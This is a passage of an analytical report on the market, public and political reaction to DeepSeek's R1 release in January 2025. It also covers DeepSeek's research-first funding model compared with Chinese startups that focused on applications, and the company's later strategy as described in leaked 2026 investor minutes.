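DeepSeek's app had passed a million downloads by Friday 24 January, according to Ariel's *DeepSeek Crossed a Million Downloads and is About to Challenge ChatGPT* (2025). Tech Edition's *DeepSeek overtakes ChatGPT as the No. 1 app on the App Store* puts the total at 2.6 million by Monday morning. Zhao says the app reached first place among free apps on Sunday 26 January, while Dawn's *Chinese AI startup DeepSeek overtakes ChatGPT on Apple App Store* (2025) gives the day as Monday. The chart mainly reflects recent downloads, so DeepSeek could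 pass ChatGPT there with far fewer users.

The investor Marc Andreessen wrote on X that Sunday, "DeepSeek R1 is AI's Sputnik moment." The Washington Times (2025) reported that Elon Musk, asked the same day whether DeepSeek had really developed its AI on a small budget, answered "Lmao no." Discussion grew over the weekend while markets were closed.

*The Reaction of Financial Markets to the Releases of DeepSeek R1* (Taboga, 2026) adopts market commentators' explanation that markets reacted late because adoption figures and outside analyses took time to circulate. This is plausible but hard to test. DeepSeek's place in the app chart gave investors no information about training costs or chips, but it may have led them to believe that others would soon act on the same news.

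### How attention spread on Bluesky

The evidence about the public is better. In *Group Dynamics of Engagement with AI Topics on Bluesky*, Huynh, Tian and Rodríguez (2026) studied 17 groups of users of the social network Bluesky, which they found through "starter packs", lists of accounts that users recommend to one another. Six of the groups had an interest in AI, including researchers, artists, and activists for and against it, and the other 11 came from academic disciplines. Huynh and colleagues collected the members' posts from 1 January to 1 March 2025 and picked out those that mentioned DeepSeek.

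Activity rose slightly soon after 20 January in the groups closest to the technology (AI research, general AI, computer science and engineering). In most other groups it stayed nearly flat until 27 January. It then peaked on 28 January in every group with enough data except the pro-AI activists, who peaked a day later. The study counts users as active for 24 hours after a post, so posting probably peaked somewhat earlier.

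Huynh and colleagues also wanted to know whether people were reacting to the news or to each other, and for this they adapted a model of epidemics. Users who have not yet posted about DeepSeek start to do so at a rate that has two parts:

rate of joining in = β × (number of followed accounts now active) + μ

Here β measures how strongly posts spread from one user to the next, and μ measures the pull of everything outside the network, such as press coverage. The researchers allowed μ to take a higher value for the 24 hours of 27 January. They estimated that value from users who followed nobody active at the time and so were unlikely to have caught the topic from their network. Users drop out of the conversation at a rate γ. The potential for spread is then

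R₀ = (β ÷ γ) × λ

where λ is larger when the members of a group follow one another more densely. If R₀ is above 1, a conversation can grow by itself at first. Below 1 it fades unless outside news keeps it going.

| Group | Members who posted about DeepSeek | Outside pull on 27 January, compared with quiet days | R₀ at the peak |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI research | 10.7% | 19 times | 1.37 |
| General AI | 21.1% | 52 times | 1.43 |
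| Pro-AI activists | 19.8% | 112 times | 1.81 |
| Anti-AI activists | 16.0% | 110 times | 1.08 |
| Computer science | 9.7% | 78 times | 1.46 |
| Economics | 5.1% | 342 times | 1.03 |
| Sociology and anthropology | 2.7% | 505 times | 1.40 |
| Genetics and biotechnology | 2.0% | 76 times | 0.74 |

Groups that reacted strongly to the news did not necessarily spread the topic strongly among their own members. The two activist groups reacted almost equally to the news, but the pro-AI activists kept each other talking for longer. Economists reacted sharply but spread the topic only weakly among themselves.

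The ratios in the third column need careful reading because they depend on how much each group discussed DeepSeek on quiet days. Sociologists had hardly mentioned it, so even a modest increase produces a very large ratio. AI researchers probably have the lowest ratio because they were already discussing DeepSeek.

The model also includes only one burst of outside news, so it wrongly counts the early reaction to the release as spread within the network. Huynh and colleagues give no margins of error for R₀, and starter packs favor prominent accounts. The two-stage timing is more reliable because it is visible in the posts. Bluesky users are not a sample of investors, but the week-long lag among non-specialists matches the lag in share prices.

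### Monday's sell-off and Tuesday's rebound

The selling began in Asia on Monday 27 January. In Tokyo, SoftBank and the chip-testing company Advantest each fell more than 8%. The Dutch company ASML, which makes chipmaking machines, fell about 7% in Amsterdam, and the German power-equipment maker Siemens Energy fell nearly 20%. DeepSeek was limiting new registrations because of what it called "large-scale malicious attacks" on its services.

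Nvidia then fell 17% in New York and lost $589 billion of market value, according to a Bloomberg story carried by The Edge Singapore. Reuters put the loss at $593 billion. Either figure was a record, exceeding Nvidia's own loss of about $279 billion in September 2024. The dollar loss was so large in large part because Nvidia had been worth about $3.5 trillion the Friday before. The percentage fall was the largest for the shares since March 2020.

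Taboga's figures compare closing prices on Friday 24 January and Monday 27 January:

| Share or index | Change |
|---|---|
| Nvidia | −17.0% |
| SOX (semiconductor companies) | −9.1% |
| Alphabet (owner of Google) | −4.2% |
| Nasdaq 100 | −3.0% |
| Microsoft | −2.1% |
| S&P 500 | −1.5% |
| Amazon | +0.2% |
| Tencent | +1.4% |
| Meta | +1.9% |
| Alibaba | +2.9% |

Fortune (2025) listed Amazon and Meta among the companies whose shares tumbled, but both closed higher. According to The Star's *U.S. stocks close mixed as AI stocks tumble* (2025), the Nasdaq Composite fell 3.07%, its worst day in less than six weeks, while the Dow Jones Industrial Average rose 0.65%. Six of the 11 sectors in the S&P 500 gained, led by consumer staples at 2.85% and health companies at 2.19%. Utilities fell along with the chipmakers because investors had been counting on data centers to buy their electricity. The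 severe losses were mostly among companies that supply AI developers, and the day was otherwise fairly ordinary.

On Tuesday Nvidia rose 8.9% and the Nasdaq 2%, but an index of chip shares rose only 1.1%, as The Star's *Nasdaq ends higher, tech shares recover from sell-off* (2025) reported. Nvidia was still almost 10% below Friday's price. The Nasdaq had recovered nearly two thirds of Monday's loss, so most of the remaining losses were in chip shares.

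### What investors inferred, and the Jevons reply

Investors sold because DeepSeek had apparently matched a leading American model with weaker chips and a training run of under $6 million. If others could do the same, a given level of AI capability would need far less computing power than investors had assumed. Technology companies would then buy fewer chips, and Nvidia's future profits would be smaller. David Morrison of the broker Trade Nation told AFP that investors had been "forced to reconsider the outlook for capital expenditure and valuations" (*DeepSeek spells crisis for American AI companies*, Fortune, 2025).

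The first step was weaker than it looked, because the cost covered only V3's final training run and was on the existing trend or moderately ahead of it. The step from efficiency to lower sales was the weakest, because it relies on demand for AI being fixed, with buyers keeping the savings instead of spending them on more AI.

The reply, which came within a day or so, was the Jevons paradox. In 1865 the English economist William Stanley Jevons observed that more efficient steam engines had increased Britain's use of coal, because they made steam power worth using in more places. *Trump calls DeepSeek a 'wake-up call' for U.S. tech* (Nolan, 2025) reports that Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, applied the idea to AI. On 28 January the journalist Jeremy Kahn argued more fully in Fortune's technology newsletter that many large organizations had held back from AI because it cost too much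 to run, so cheaper models could make many more uses worthwhile.

The paradox holds only if customers respond strongly enough to lower prices. Suppose a task needs a tenth of the computing power it did before, and its price also falls to a tenth. If customers then run five times as many tasks, total demand for computing power falls by half. If they run 20 times as many, it doubles. The break-even point is ten times as many, which economists express as a price elasticity of demand of one. Nobody had a good estimate of the elasticity for AI in January 2025, so the Jevons argument showed that the investors' conclusion did not follow, but not that the opposite was true.

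Kahn added that Nvidia's lead was greatest in chips for training models, and that it faced stronger competition in chips for running them, from AMD, Groq, and Google's and Amazon's own designs. Nvidia might therefore end up with a smaller share of a larger market, though its revenue could still grow.

Demand for chips could also hold up without new customers. Miles Brundage, a policy researcher who had recently left OpenAI, pointed out that developers have many ways to turn computing power into better performance. A company that learned DeepSeek's methods could keep all its chips and train a stronger model. Nvidia made a related point in its own defense, calling R1 an example of "test time scaling", the use of more computing power while a model is answering. A reasoning model that is cheap to train can therefore still need a lot of computing power when people use it.

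Nadella and Nvidia both had large financial stakes in this view. They were right about the direction for at least the next year and a half, during which Taboga finds no decline in demand for AI chips.

### Separating DeepSeek from other news

Traders had other concerns besides DeepSeek. On Sunday Trump had threatened Colombia with tariffs in a dispute over deportation flights. The Federal Reserve and the European Central Bank were about to decide on interest rates, and Microsoft and Meta were due to report earnings. CME Group described a general flight from risk into government bonds and safe currencies, which probably explains some of Monday's gains in consumer staples.

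The causes are hard to separate because the stock market affected everything else. Dolan noted in *Maybe Fed should fret a bit about an AI wobble* that two-year Treasury yields fell by as much as a tenth of a percentage point as traders bet on more interest rate cuts. Falling yields normally help share prices.

Taboga therefore warns that his price changes do not estimate DeepSeek's effect. The falls may not even be upper limits on it, since good news elsewhere could have offset part of the damage. This caution matters more for the indices than for Nvidia. If Nvidia normally moved twice as far as the S&P 500, the index's 1.5% drop would account for only three percentage points of Nvidia's 17% fall. Even three points is too high, because Nvidia's own fall helped pull the index down.

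An event study is a more rigorous way to make this correction. It uses earlier data to predict how each share should have moved given the market that day, and the abnormal return is the difference between the actual and predicted moves. Zhao's study, the most careful one on DeepSeek, covers 3,474 American companies, excluding AI developers and makers of computers and chips. It compares the 733 that had mentioned generative AI in earnings calls during 2023 and 2024 with the rest. From 21 to 28 January, those 733 did about 1.2 percentage points better, after controlling for industry, size and other characteristics.

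This fits the idea that cheap open models are good for companies that use AI. The advantage did not reverse over the following month. Zhao found no such effect in the six trading days before the release, or for companies that had talked about tariffs instead.

Those checks don't rule out an effect from Stargate, which Trump announced on the first day of the window and which could also have raised the share prices of companies interested in AI. But a narrower window, from 24 to 28 January, still gives a significant result. Zhao's estimate of the total gain, $200 billion, is about a third of what Nvidia lost in a day, and even that is probably too high. It applies the average effect to the combined value of all 733 companies, although the effect was stronger among small ones.

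The AI developers and hardware companies that Zhao set aside had an average abnormal return of −4.6% over the same days, including Tuesday's rebound. *Silicon Disruption*, a 2025 event study of American chipmakers, also found a significant negative reaction.

Alkhairi, Yulia and colleagues (2026), in *Deepseek's Launch Market Reaction on American Techology Sector Issuers*, report negative abnormal returns for 11 large technology companies before, during and after the release, and conclude that DeepSeek disrupted the market. The losses before 20 January count against that conclusion, because R1 can't have caused them and whatever did may have continued afterwards.

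### What politicians and executives said

Chuck Schumer, the Democratic leader in the Senate, referred to "today's announcement from China" in remarks about DeepSeek on Monday 27 January, which the Congressional Record printed as *Artificial Intelligence* (2025). DeepSeek had made no such announcement that day, and R1 was already a week old. In a longer speech, apparently given on Tuesday and published by his office as *Leader Schumer Floor Remarks On The Need To Expand Bipartisan Efforts*, he said the app had reached first place "within hours" of the announcement. Like many others, Schumer evidently treated the sell-off as the start of the story.

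Trump told House Republicans on Monday that DeepSeek was "a wake-up call for our industries." News reports often quoted only that remark, but he also regarded a cheaper method as "a positive" because American companies could adopt it and spend less. He qualified his comments on the cost with "If it's fact, and if it's true, and nobody really knows if it is," according to NTD's *Trump Says China's DeepSeek a 'Wake-Up Call' for US Tech Companies*.

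Most politicians saw DeepSeek as support for what they already wanted. Schumer argued that it justified the bipartisan work on AI he had led in the previous Congress. David Sacks, Trump's AI adviser, said it proved Trump was right to revoke President Biden's executive order on AI, which Sacks thought had held American companies back. R1 was hardly evidence that the order had held them back, since OpenAI had announced o1 while it was in force. Senator Mike Rounds, a Republican, insisted that the country was "on the right track," as Bloomberg Government's *China's DeepSeek AI Model Triggers Urgency, Skepticism on Hill* reported.

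Sam Altman of OpenAI called R1 an "impressive model" on Monday and said his company would bring some releases forward. On Friday 31 January OpenAI released o3-mini, a small and inexpensive reasoning model. It had said in December that o3-mini would arrive around the end of January, so the timing does not show that the release was a response to DeepSeek. By the time of the release, OpenAI was also alleging that DeepSeek had trained on the outputs of OpenAI's models.

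Wall Street skeptics doubted different things. Brian Jacobsen of Annex Wealth Management said the news might be overstated, in which case the market could reverse. Richard Hunter of Interactive Investor took the concern seriously but thought it far too early to call DeepSeek an "existential threat" to its American competitors. Dan Ives of Wedbush Securities accepted that some of the engineering was impressive but said no major American company would build its AI systems on DeepSeek. Within weeks Microsoft and Amazon were offering R1 to their cloud customers. That is not quite the same as building their own systems on it, but it suggests Ives underestimated the demand.

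### How well the Sputnik comparison fits

The Soviet Union launched Sputnik 1, the first artificial satellite, in October 1957. The comparison with R1 best describes the American reaction. In both cases, a rival that the public had assumed was behind did something anyone could check, by picking up a radio signal in 1957 or downloading an app in 2025. Specialists were less surprised than the public. Soviet officials had announced their satellite plans in advance, and DeepSeek had put a preview of R1 online in November 2024.

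The achievements were quite different. Sputnik was the first artificial satellite, and the United States had none in orbit until the end of January 1958. R1 roughly equaled a model that OpenAI had announced four months earlier. Sputnik also had direct military significance, since the rocket that launched it had been built to deliver a nuclear warhead to another continent. R1 was a commercial product that ran on American chips.

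Openness may be the largest difference between R1 and Sputnik. American engineers could download R1 on the day of its release and read how DeepSeek had made it, but they could not take apart the rocket that launched Sputnik. Trump's remark that American companies would be "doing that too" fits this difference better than Andreessen's slogan. The timing of the policy response also differed. Congress created NASA the year after Sputnik, whereas Trump announced the $500 billion for Stargate six days before the sell-off.

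Liu and Widder (2026), in *The 'AI Arms Race' is Unhinged*, object to the comparison on other grounds. They studied how American officials, Chinese state media and internet users in both countries discussed DeepSeek. China's official Xinhua news agency celebrated R1 as an "arrival out of nowhere" that had put China ahead. Users of the Chinese site Zhihu were less enthusiastic and pointed out that DeepSeek still depended on Nvidia's software. Users of the American site Reddit talked about Nvidia's share price.

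Liu and Widder conclude that talk of a race helps create one, because it justifies spending and restrictions that people later cite as proof of the race. The argument goes too far if it means there was no contest, since R1 and o1 were rival products with comparable scores. But it explains why the Sputnik story suited officials on both sides. Xinhua's version was no more accurate than Schumer's, because DeepSeek had been publishing increasingly strong models for more than a year.

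## DeepSeek as a research company in a market that favored applications

DeepSeek could spend that year improving its models without worrying much about customers, because its founder, Liang Wenfeng, funded it through his hedge fund. He explained the arrangement to Waves in two interviews, in May 2023 and July 2024, and told prospective investors much the same at a 2026 meeting whose minutes leaked. At the time of the interviews, prominent Chinese investors and executives were arguing that the country had too many companies training models and too few building products with them.

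### What High-Flyer paid for

Liang studied AI at Zhejiang University and founded High-Flyer in 2015. In 2021 it managed about 100 billion yuan (some $15 billion at the time). Yu (2023), in *The Madness of High-Flyer*, reported that the firm set up an AI company in 2019 and spent about 200 million yuan on a cluster of 1,100 GPUs. It then spent 1 billion yuan on a second cluster, which held its A100s. By one count in the Chinese press, at most five companies in China had over 10,000 GPUs in 2023.

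Liang said trading alone would have needed only a few GPUs, and he bought the rest mainly out of curiosity about what AI could do. He compared the cluster to a piano that a family buys because it can afford one and has people who are eager to play. His explanation probably understates the commercial motive, since he also mentioned researching how to model the whole financial market.

Venture capital did not suit Liang's plans for DeepSeek. By May 2023 he had talked to several funds and found that they wanted products quickly, because they would need to sell their stakes. He said a company could replicate an existing model within a few training runs by following public papers, or simply adapt an open model. Research required many experiments and comparisons, so it needed more computing power and better people. Liang admitted that he probably couldn't find a commercial reason to do it. High-Flyer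 had a research budget, and he said it could also redirect some of the hundreds of millions of yuan it gave to charity each year.

By July 2024 DeepSeek was the only one of China's seven leading model startups with no outside capital and no consumer application, according to the interview ChinaTalk translated. Liang said he had no plans to raise money in the short term. He raised none for more than a year after R1 made the company famous, although Tencent and Alibaba both tried to invest, according to GZERO Media's *DeepSeek says no to outside investment for now*.

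He also argued that a company should give its work away, because secrecy gives only a temporary advantage in a fast-moving field. Even OpenAI's secrecy, he said, had not stopped others from catching up. Rivals could not easily copy a team that had learned how to innovate, and researchers like to see other people build on their work. In his view, DeepSeek therefore lost nothing by publishing. DeepSeek hardly depended on sales in 2024, so he could say this more easily than a company that stood to lose business to competitors hosting its models at lower prices.

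### Liang's argument for original research

Most Chinese startups in 2024 built on the design of Meta's Llama. Liang thought this was reasonable for a company that wanted to release an application soon, but DeepSeek's goal was artificial general intelligence (AGI), AI that can do roughly any intellectual task a person can, and he expected to pursue it with limited resources. He estimated that Llama's design was already two generations behind the best foreign work in training efficiency and running costs, so a company that copied it would be inefficient too.

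His estimate that Chinese developers needed four times the computing power for the same result is part of this argument. If he was right, a Chinese company with 10,000 chips could achieve only what a leading foreign one achieved with 2,500. It could try to buy four times as many chips, which the export rules made difficult, or find better methods, which would save money. The best foreign developers no longer published their methods, so finding better ones meant doing original research.

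The factor of four was a guess, and Liang offered no measurements to support it. It was out of date within five months, at least for DeepSeek, which by then had trained V3 with far less computing power than Meta had used for its largest Llama model.

Liang also argued that for thirty years Chinese companies had waited for better hardware and software to arrive from abroad every 18 months, as if Moore's law (the regular doubling of the number of transistors on a chip) happened by itself. Generations of mostly Western engineers had worked to bring it about, and China, he said, was now rich enough to contribute. He thought Chinese companies lacked confidence and did not know how to organize talented people for research. Given the profits of ByteDance and Tencent, he did not think capital was the obstacle. When ChatGPT came out, investors and big companies had decided that the gap was too wide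 and had turned to applications.

If he was right, Western observers' low expectations of Chinese AI were partly self-fulfilling, because many of the people deciding what to fund in China shared them. But a national interest in original research doesn't give any one company a reason to pay for it, especially if the company publishes the results. Unlike most other founders, Liang could ignore this problem because High-Flyer was paying.

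### The case for applications

Robin Li, Baidu's chief executive, made the opposite argument at a conference in Shenzhen in November 2023. He said China needed a million AI applications but not a hundred large models (South China Morning Post's *Chinese tech companies' frenzy over AI large language models*). He cited a count of 238 Chinese language models in October, up from 79 in June. He also criticized companies and even cities for stocking up on chips to train their own models from scratch (Reuters' *Baidu CEO warns China's rush to develop AI models risks wasting resources*). He compared models to operating systems, saying software developers need only a few to write any number of programs.

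This was a sensible complaint in a country short of advanced chips, where each redundant model used computing power that could have gone to a better one. Li also had a business interest in making it, because Baidu had already trained its own model, Ernie, and would benefit if other companies gave up on theirs and became its customers. He held the same position the following summer, when he told Chinese developers to compete in applications instead of technology (Liu, 2024, *Use of Large Language Models Is More Important Than Tech*).

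Zhu Xiaohu (Allen Zhu) of GSR Ventures was the best-known skeptic among investors. He said he believed in applications that could "commercialise immediately" and had put no money into companies focused on language models in 2023 (South China Morning Post's *Chinese venture capitalist Allen Zhu steers clear*). He called the founders of Baichuan and Moonshot excellent technologists but said they had not made clear to him how they would earn money. He thought other funds were investing for fear of missing out. Lu Zhiwu, an AI professor who advised a startup, complained that investors always asked him how he would make money and beat the big technology companies. These were fair questions from people managing other people's savings. When Waves asked Liang about Zhu, Liang called Zhu's position logically consistent but better suited to companies that make money fast.

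Kai-Fu Lee was running a model company himself, so his argument was more about management. In March 2024 he said that too many startups were run by researchers who cared only about making a great model, and that this "science fair phase needs to end" (Hetzner (2024), in *Leading China VC Kai-Fu Lee warns an investor reckoning is coming*). He said Google had lost its lead to OpenAI by letting its researchers pursue too many competing ideas. He preferred the example of Huawei, which took up an obscure discovery by a Turkish researcher, concentrated on commercializing it and came to dominate 5G equipment. He warned that a startup where everybody can try their ideas will quickly run out of money.

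DeepSeek worked the way Lee warned against. Liang told Waves that anyone on the team could use the training cluster without approval, and that V2's compressed attention began as one young researcher's personal interest. Lee could still be right about startups in general, because DeepSeek had a hedge fund to keep it from running out of money.

DeepSeek's price cuts of May 2024 then strengthened the case for applications. If several companies sell similar models for almost nothing, a startup can hardly recover the cost of training another, while a company that builds products gets its main input cheaply. The World Economic Forum (2024) published this argument that June, describing models as commodities and the price war as good for application startups' profits.

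### Startups that cut back

Investors were still funding companies that developed models. Baichuan raised $300 million from Tencent, Alibaba and the phone maker Xiaomi in October 2023, according to South China Morning Post's *China's 4 new 'AI tigers'*. By the end of 2024 six startups had valuations of more than $1 billion each: Zhipu, Moonshot, MiniMax, Baichuan, StepFun and Lee's 01.AI. Caixin Global's *Chinese AI Startups Make Gains in Challenge to U.S.-based OpenAI* (2025) described them as facing both the chip restrictions and competition from China's internet giants. So founders in China could raise a lot of money to train models, but they usually had to develop products at the same time.

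The Chinese outlet 36Kr reported in 2024 that two of the six, which it did not name, had reduced their pre-training teams and moved toward applications (KrASIA's *Two of China's AI tigers abandon pre-trained models to pursue app-driven growth*). Pre-training is the first and most expensive stage of training, in which a model learns to continue text. Baidu denied a rumor in September that it might also stop developing general-purpose models. Pandaily's *01.AI Plans to Establish An Independent AI Gaming Company* attributed the change of mood to slower technical progress and hesitant investors, and noted that the startups no longer shared the goal of becoming China's OpenAI.

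01.AI is the clearest case. 36Kr reported that the company laid off its entire pre-training and infrastructure teams in mid-December 2024, and that many of them then received offers from Alibaba. Lee said rumors that he had sold the teams were completely false (TechNode's *01.AI refutes rumors of selling teams to Alibaba* (2025)). But he confirmed that 01.AI had set up an Alibaba-led joint laboratory with Alibaba, and said he had kept a small training team. He told 36Kr that a startup would not survive by buying more GPUs to train large models (KrASIA's *Kai-Fu Lee sets the record straight on 01.AI's pivot*).

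In an interview that Longport reposted, Lee said that no company should be obsessed with pre-training once its results are no better than those of the open models. This is a good rule for most companies, and V3, released in late December, made the open models much harder to beat. But somebody has to train the open models, and Lee's rule doesn't explain why a Chinese startup would do it. In early December 2024 he also predicted that the shift from foundation models to applications would be the biggest event in AI in 2025 (Sun (2024), in *AGI Likely to Occur in Seven Years, Says 01.Ai Founder Lee*), but by the end of January the release of a foundation model seemed to be a bigger one.

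### Whether DeepSeek was an exception

DeepSeek's success may mean that Chinese research on foundation models was stronger in general than outsiders knew, or that DeepSeek was an outlier in a country that was otherwise following. The best evidence is what other Chinese developers had released before they could react to R1.

On 20 January 2025, the day DeepSeek released R1, Moonshot published a paper on its own reasoning model, Kimi k1.5. It reported 77.5% on AIME 2024, about two points below R1 and o1. Like DeepSeek, Moonshot had used reinforcement learning with rewards for correct final answers, without a second model to predict the reward. Moonshot can't have copied this from the R1 paper, so two Chinese startups had found similar methods at about the same time, when OpenAI had not published its own. Moonshot did not release the weights, which probably helps explain why so few people outside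 China noticed.

Alibaba released the weights of its reasoning model QwQ-32B-Preview in November 2024. The model was much weaker than R1, scoring 50% on AIME, but was about a twentieth of the size. DeepSeek built four of its six distilled models on Alibaba's Qwen models. Zhipu grew out of a research group at Tsinghua University and in 2022, before ChatGPT, helped release GLM-130B, one of the largest open language models of its time. ByteDance released Doubao 1.5 Pro two days after R1, but this is weaker evidence of research at other Chinese companies because outsiders could not inspect the closed model.

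*DeepSeek isn't China's only new AI model* (Lim, 2025) reported on 28 January that some analysts were calling the flurry of Chinese releases "coordinated psyops". Chinese companies like to finish work before the Lunar New Year, which fell on the 29th, and that is enough to explain the timing without a conspiracy.

The first reading is closer to the truth on capability. DeepSeek led the others by months at most, and a Western observer who had tested the best Chinese models in December 2024 would have found several good ones. All of these reasoning models followed o1, so they are better evidence of fast independent rediscovery than of the originality Liang wanted.

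The second reading is right about the company. DeepSeek's way of working was rare in China and would have been rare in the United States too. No other leading Chinese developer had a founder who could pay for years of research himself, and none had released a model as strong as R1 together with its weights and a detailed account of the method. Alibaba, which came closest, expected open models to bring customers to its cloud business.

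### What Chinese companies did after R1

After R1, stronger developers saw that a better model could bring in users without advertising, and several put more effort into research and released more of the results. Weaker developers lost their main reason to train their own models, because R1 was good and free to use.

| Company | Position in 2024 | Change in 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Alibaba | Open-weight Qwen models alongside a cloud business | Released the open-weight Qwen3 family in April and a new consumer app in November |
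| ByteDance | Leading chatbot, closed models | Began a long-term research program, Seed Edge, and kept its best models closed |
| Moonshot | Kimi chatbot, heavily advertised | Cut advertising and released the open-weight Kimi K2 in July |
| Zhipu | Models for companies and government bodies | Released the open-weight GLM-4.5 in July |
| MiniMax | Consumer apps and its own models | Released the open-weight reasoning model M1 in June |
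| Tencent | Its own Hunyuan models | Added R1 to its chatbot and WeChat search, kept training Hunyuan |
| Baidu | Closed Ernie models | Added R1 to its search engine and released the weights of Ernie 4.5 in June |
| Baichuan | General-purpose models | Narrowed its work to medicine |
| 01.AI | Its own Yi models | Built its business on DeepSeek's models |

Moonshot changed the most, from a company known for its advertising in 2024 to one known by mid-2025 for K2, a model with a trillion parameters. Not everything in the table is a response to DeepSeek. ByteDance set up Seed Edge in January, before the sell-off, and MiniMax also released open weights that month. At the Shanghai Forum in 2026, a MiniMax vice president explained that the company was committed to general-purpose models because one model can serve every customer in over 200 languages, which makes it easier to sell worldwide than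 almost any other product.

Lee took the other direction. After demand for DeepSeek from Chinese chief executives surged in late January, 01.AI made DeepSeek its "primary bet" and adapted the models for clients in finance, gaming and law. He now said that only a company with hundreds of millions of users, such as Alibaba, ByteDance, Google or DeepSeek, could justify pre-training, The Decoder reported. In March 2025 he predicted that Chinese model development would consolidate around DeepSeek, Alibaba and ByteDance (TechNode, *01.AI founder Kai-Fu Lee predicts the endgame of China's AI models*, 2025). That list was too short, because Moonshot and Zhipu were both still training large models in 2026, though neither had close to hundreds of millions of users.

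Investors disagreed about what R1 meant for startups. According to Zhang (2025), Wu Shichun of Plum Ventures said that even the big companies now looked like stepping stones for DeepSeek, and he mocked some AI unicorns as "unipigs" that raised a lot of money and earned little. Zhu saw R1 as another reason for startups not to train their own models, since they could use DeepSeek's for free, but he did not think applications were an easy business either. In TMTPost's *Chinese Venture Capitalist Calls AI Applications "Shell Wrappers"*, he says that an AI application has no built-in protection from competitors, so a company has to get it from special hardware, private data or a close fit with how its customers work.

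Zhu and Lee could reasonably feel that events had confirmed their advice, since most startups were better off building on somebody else's model. They had been wrong mainly in doubting that a small Chinese company could build such a model.

### What the government's AI+ policy favors

The Chinese government's main AI policy leans toward applications. Premier Li Qiang introduced the "AI+" initiative in March 2024, well before R1, and in August 2025 the State Council, China's cabinet, published detailed guidelines for using AI in science, industry, consumption, public welfare, government and international cooperation. The targets for adoption of new smart devices and AI agents are more than 70% by 2027 and more than 90% by 2030. The guidelines also include support for stronger foundation models, computing power and open-source software, but set no comparable numerical targets for them.

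Much of this policy matches Robin Li's views, but it is also compatible with DeepSeek's work, because a government that wants AI in every industry benefits from cheap models that anyone may install. After R1's release, many Chinese companies and government bodies connected DeepSeek's models to their internal systems. ChinaTalk's *The DeepSeek Thesis* calls much of this a fad, although some of the business customers stayed.

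Officials had also noticed Liang before American investors did. On the day of R1's release, he joined older academics and heads of state-owned companies at a symposium where the premier asked for opinions on government policy (Fidelity's *DeepSeek founder Liang Wenfeng puts focus on Chinese innovation*). His attendance shows official interest, but not that the state had directed or paid for DeepSeek's research.

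### The leaked investor meeting

In May 2026, while DeepSeek was raising outside money for the first time, Liang spoke to investors for nearly four hours. Minutes of the meeting leaked in July and spread quickly on Chinese social media. DeepSeek has not confirmed them, but *What Did Liang Wenfeng Talk About in a Closed Meeting of 3 Hours 44 Minutes?* (Li and Wen, 2026) cites an institutional investor in DeepSeek who said the contents were genuine. *DeepSeek said to tell backers of funding pause after viral posts* (Fan and Li, 2026) reported that Liang was frustrated enough by the leak to suspend a second funding round, though Bloomberg had not verified the minutes at the time.

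TMTPost's *DeepSeek Founder Prioritizes AGI Rather Than Profits* (2026) had already reported on 22 May that Liang was telling investors research would come before commercialization, so the main point does not depend on the leak. The exact words are less certain because several versions circulated.

According to the minutes, Liang called his strategy "restraint". He thought DeepSeek had probably been right not to pursue consumers in 2025, comparing the small opportunities so far to sesame seeds and the much larger one still to come to a watermelon. He regarded consumer and business products as by-products of the work on AGI. DeepSeek would not make video generators or 3D tools, which he considered off the main path. At one point the company hardly wanted to maintain its consumer service, but the users would not leave. Most of this strategy was already evident in the 2023 interview, although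 Feng (2026), in *DeepSeek founder Liang Wenfeng's surprising philosophy revealed in leak*, treats the minutes as an unprecedented view of it.

DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, said the first purpose of the next model was to help the company's own researchers build its successor faster (The Low Down's *Full transcript of DeepSeek founder Liang Wenfeng's fundraising meeting*). He put coding agents, programs that write and test software with little supervision, ahead of agents for finance or medicine because a coding agent can do many different things. He considered false statements by the models a product problem to fix eventually, but not a priority. He thought the most important unsolved problem was continual learning, a model's ability to keep acquiring knowledge after its training.

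Liang also explained how a company can charge for a model that it gives away. DeepSeek set its prices to recover the cost of its equipment in ten months, which he described as a sixfold profit. The two figures are consistent if the equipment lasts about five years. Another company may host the same weights, but it can't make money at DeepSeek's price if its costs are higher. If DeepSeek tried to earn a hundredfold profit, a competitor could offer the same model at a twentyfold profit and take its customers, so restraint in pricing was good business as well as a principle.

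Liang said that demand was inelastic at DeepSeek's prices, which bears on the Jevons argument of January 2025. He thought customers would use about as many tokens if the price doubled, and that a further cut would add little. This is one seller's impression, and it applies only to prices that were already very low. But it suggests that the later growth in demand for AI came more from new abilities, such as agents, than from cheaper tokens.

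The company's revenue fits his claim that he had not tried very hard to sell. In early 2025 DeepSeek published a calculation that its service could bring in $562,027 a day, 545% more than the cost of running it. At that rate it would have taken in about $205 million in a year. But the figure was hypothetical and assumed that every user paid R1's full price. Many paid nothing, so *The DeepSeek Thesis* is wrong to treat it as money that R1 earned. The Information (2026), in *DeepSeek's Revenue Reaches $70 Million as of July*, puts revenue for the first seven months of 2026 at $70.7 million, roughly ten times the total for 2025, which implies sales of only about $7 million that year.

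Liang told the investors that DeepSeek might earn a few hundred million dollars from businesses in 2026. To reach even $200 million, it would have to take in about two and a half times as much per month from August to December as it had until then. He said that DeepSeek, unlike AT&T's research laboratory Bell Labs, needed to commercialize its work because the government would not give it a cent. In the worst case, he said, it could live on selling access to its models.

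His explanation of China's lag had changed the most. In 2024 he told Waves that the real gap was between originality and imitation, and that more investment did not mean more innovation. In the 2026 minutes he attributed nearly every difference from the American companies, including differences in talent, to computing resources, and expected China's role to be producing the most AI at the lowest price. He may have learned this from two more years of building models, but he was also asking his listeners for about 30 billion yuan of a 50 billion yuan funding round, with the rest coming from him.

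## Who built DeepSeek's models, and the competition for AI researchers

In 2026, Liang told investors that even differences in talent came down to computing resources, but he had earlier stressed the importance of talent. In the July 2024 interview, he said that the world's top 50 AI experts might not be in China, but "perhaps we can train such talents ourselves." He also said that nobody on the V2 team had come back from overseas. If that was true, DeepSeek had come close to the American frontier with people who had never studied at American universities or been affected by American visa rules.

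The best-known attempt to check this is *A Deep Peek into DeepSeek AI's Talent and Implications for US Innovation* (Zegart and Johnston, 2025). Amy Zegart studies technology and national security at the Hoover Institution, a research institute at Stanford University, where Emerson Johnston was then a master's student. The paper's main conclusion holds up well, but many of its numbers do not.

### The careers of 223 authors

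Zegart and Johnston collected the names of 223 people from five DeepSeek papers, from the January 2024 paper on the company's first language model to the R1 paper a year later. They looked them up in OpenAlex, a free catalog of scholarly publications. Its author profiles list the institutions printed on researchers' papers and how often other papers cite their work. OpenAlex had profiles for 211 of the 223 and affiliations for 201. Zegart and Johnston then ordered each person's affiliations by year to trace career paths, such as from China to the United States and back.

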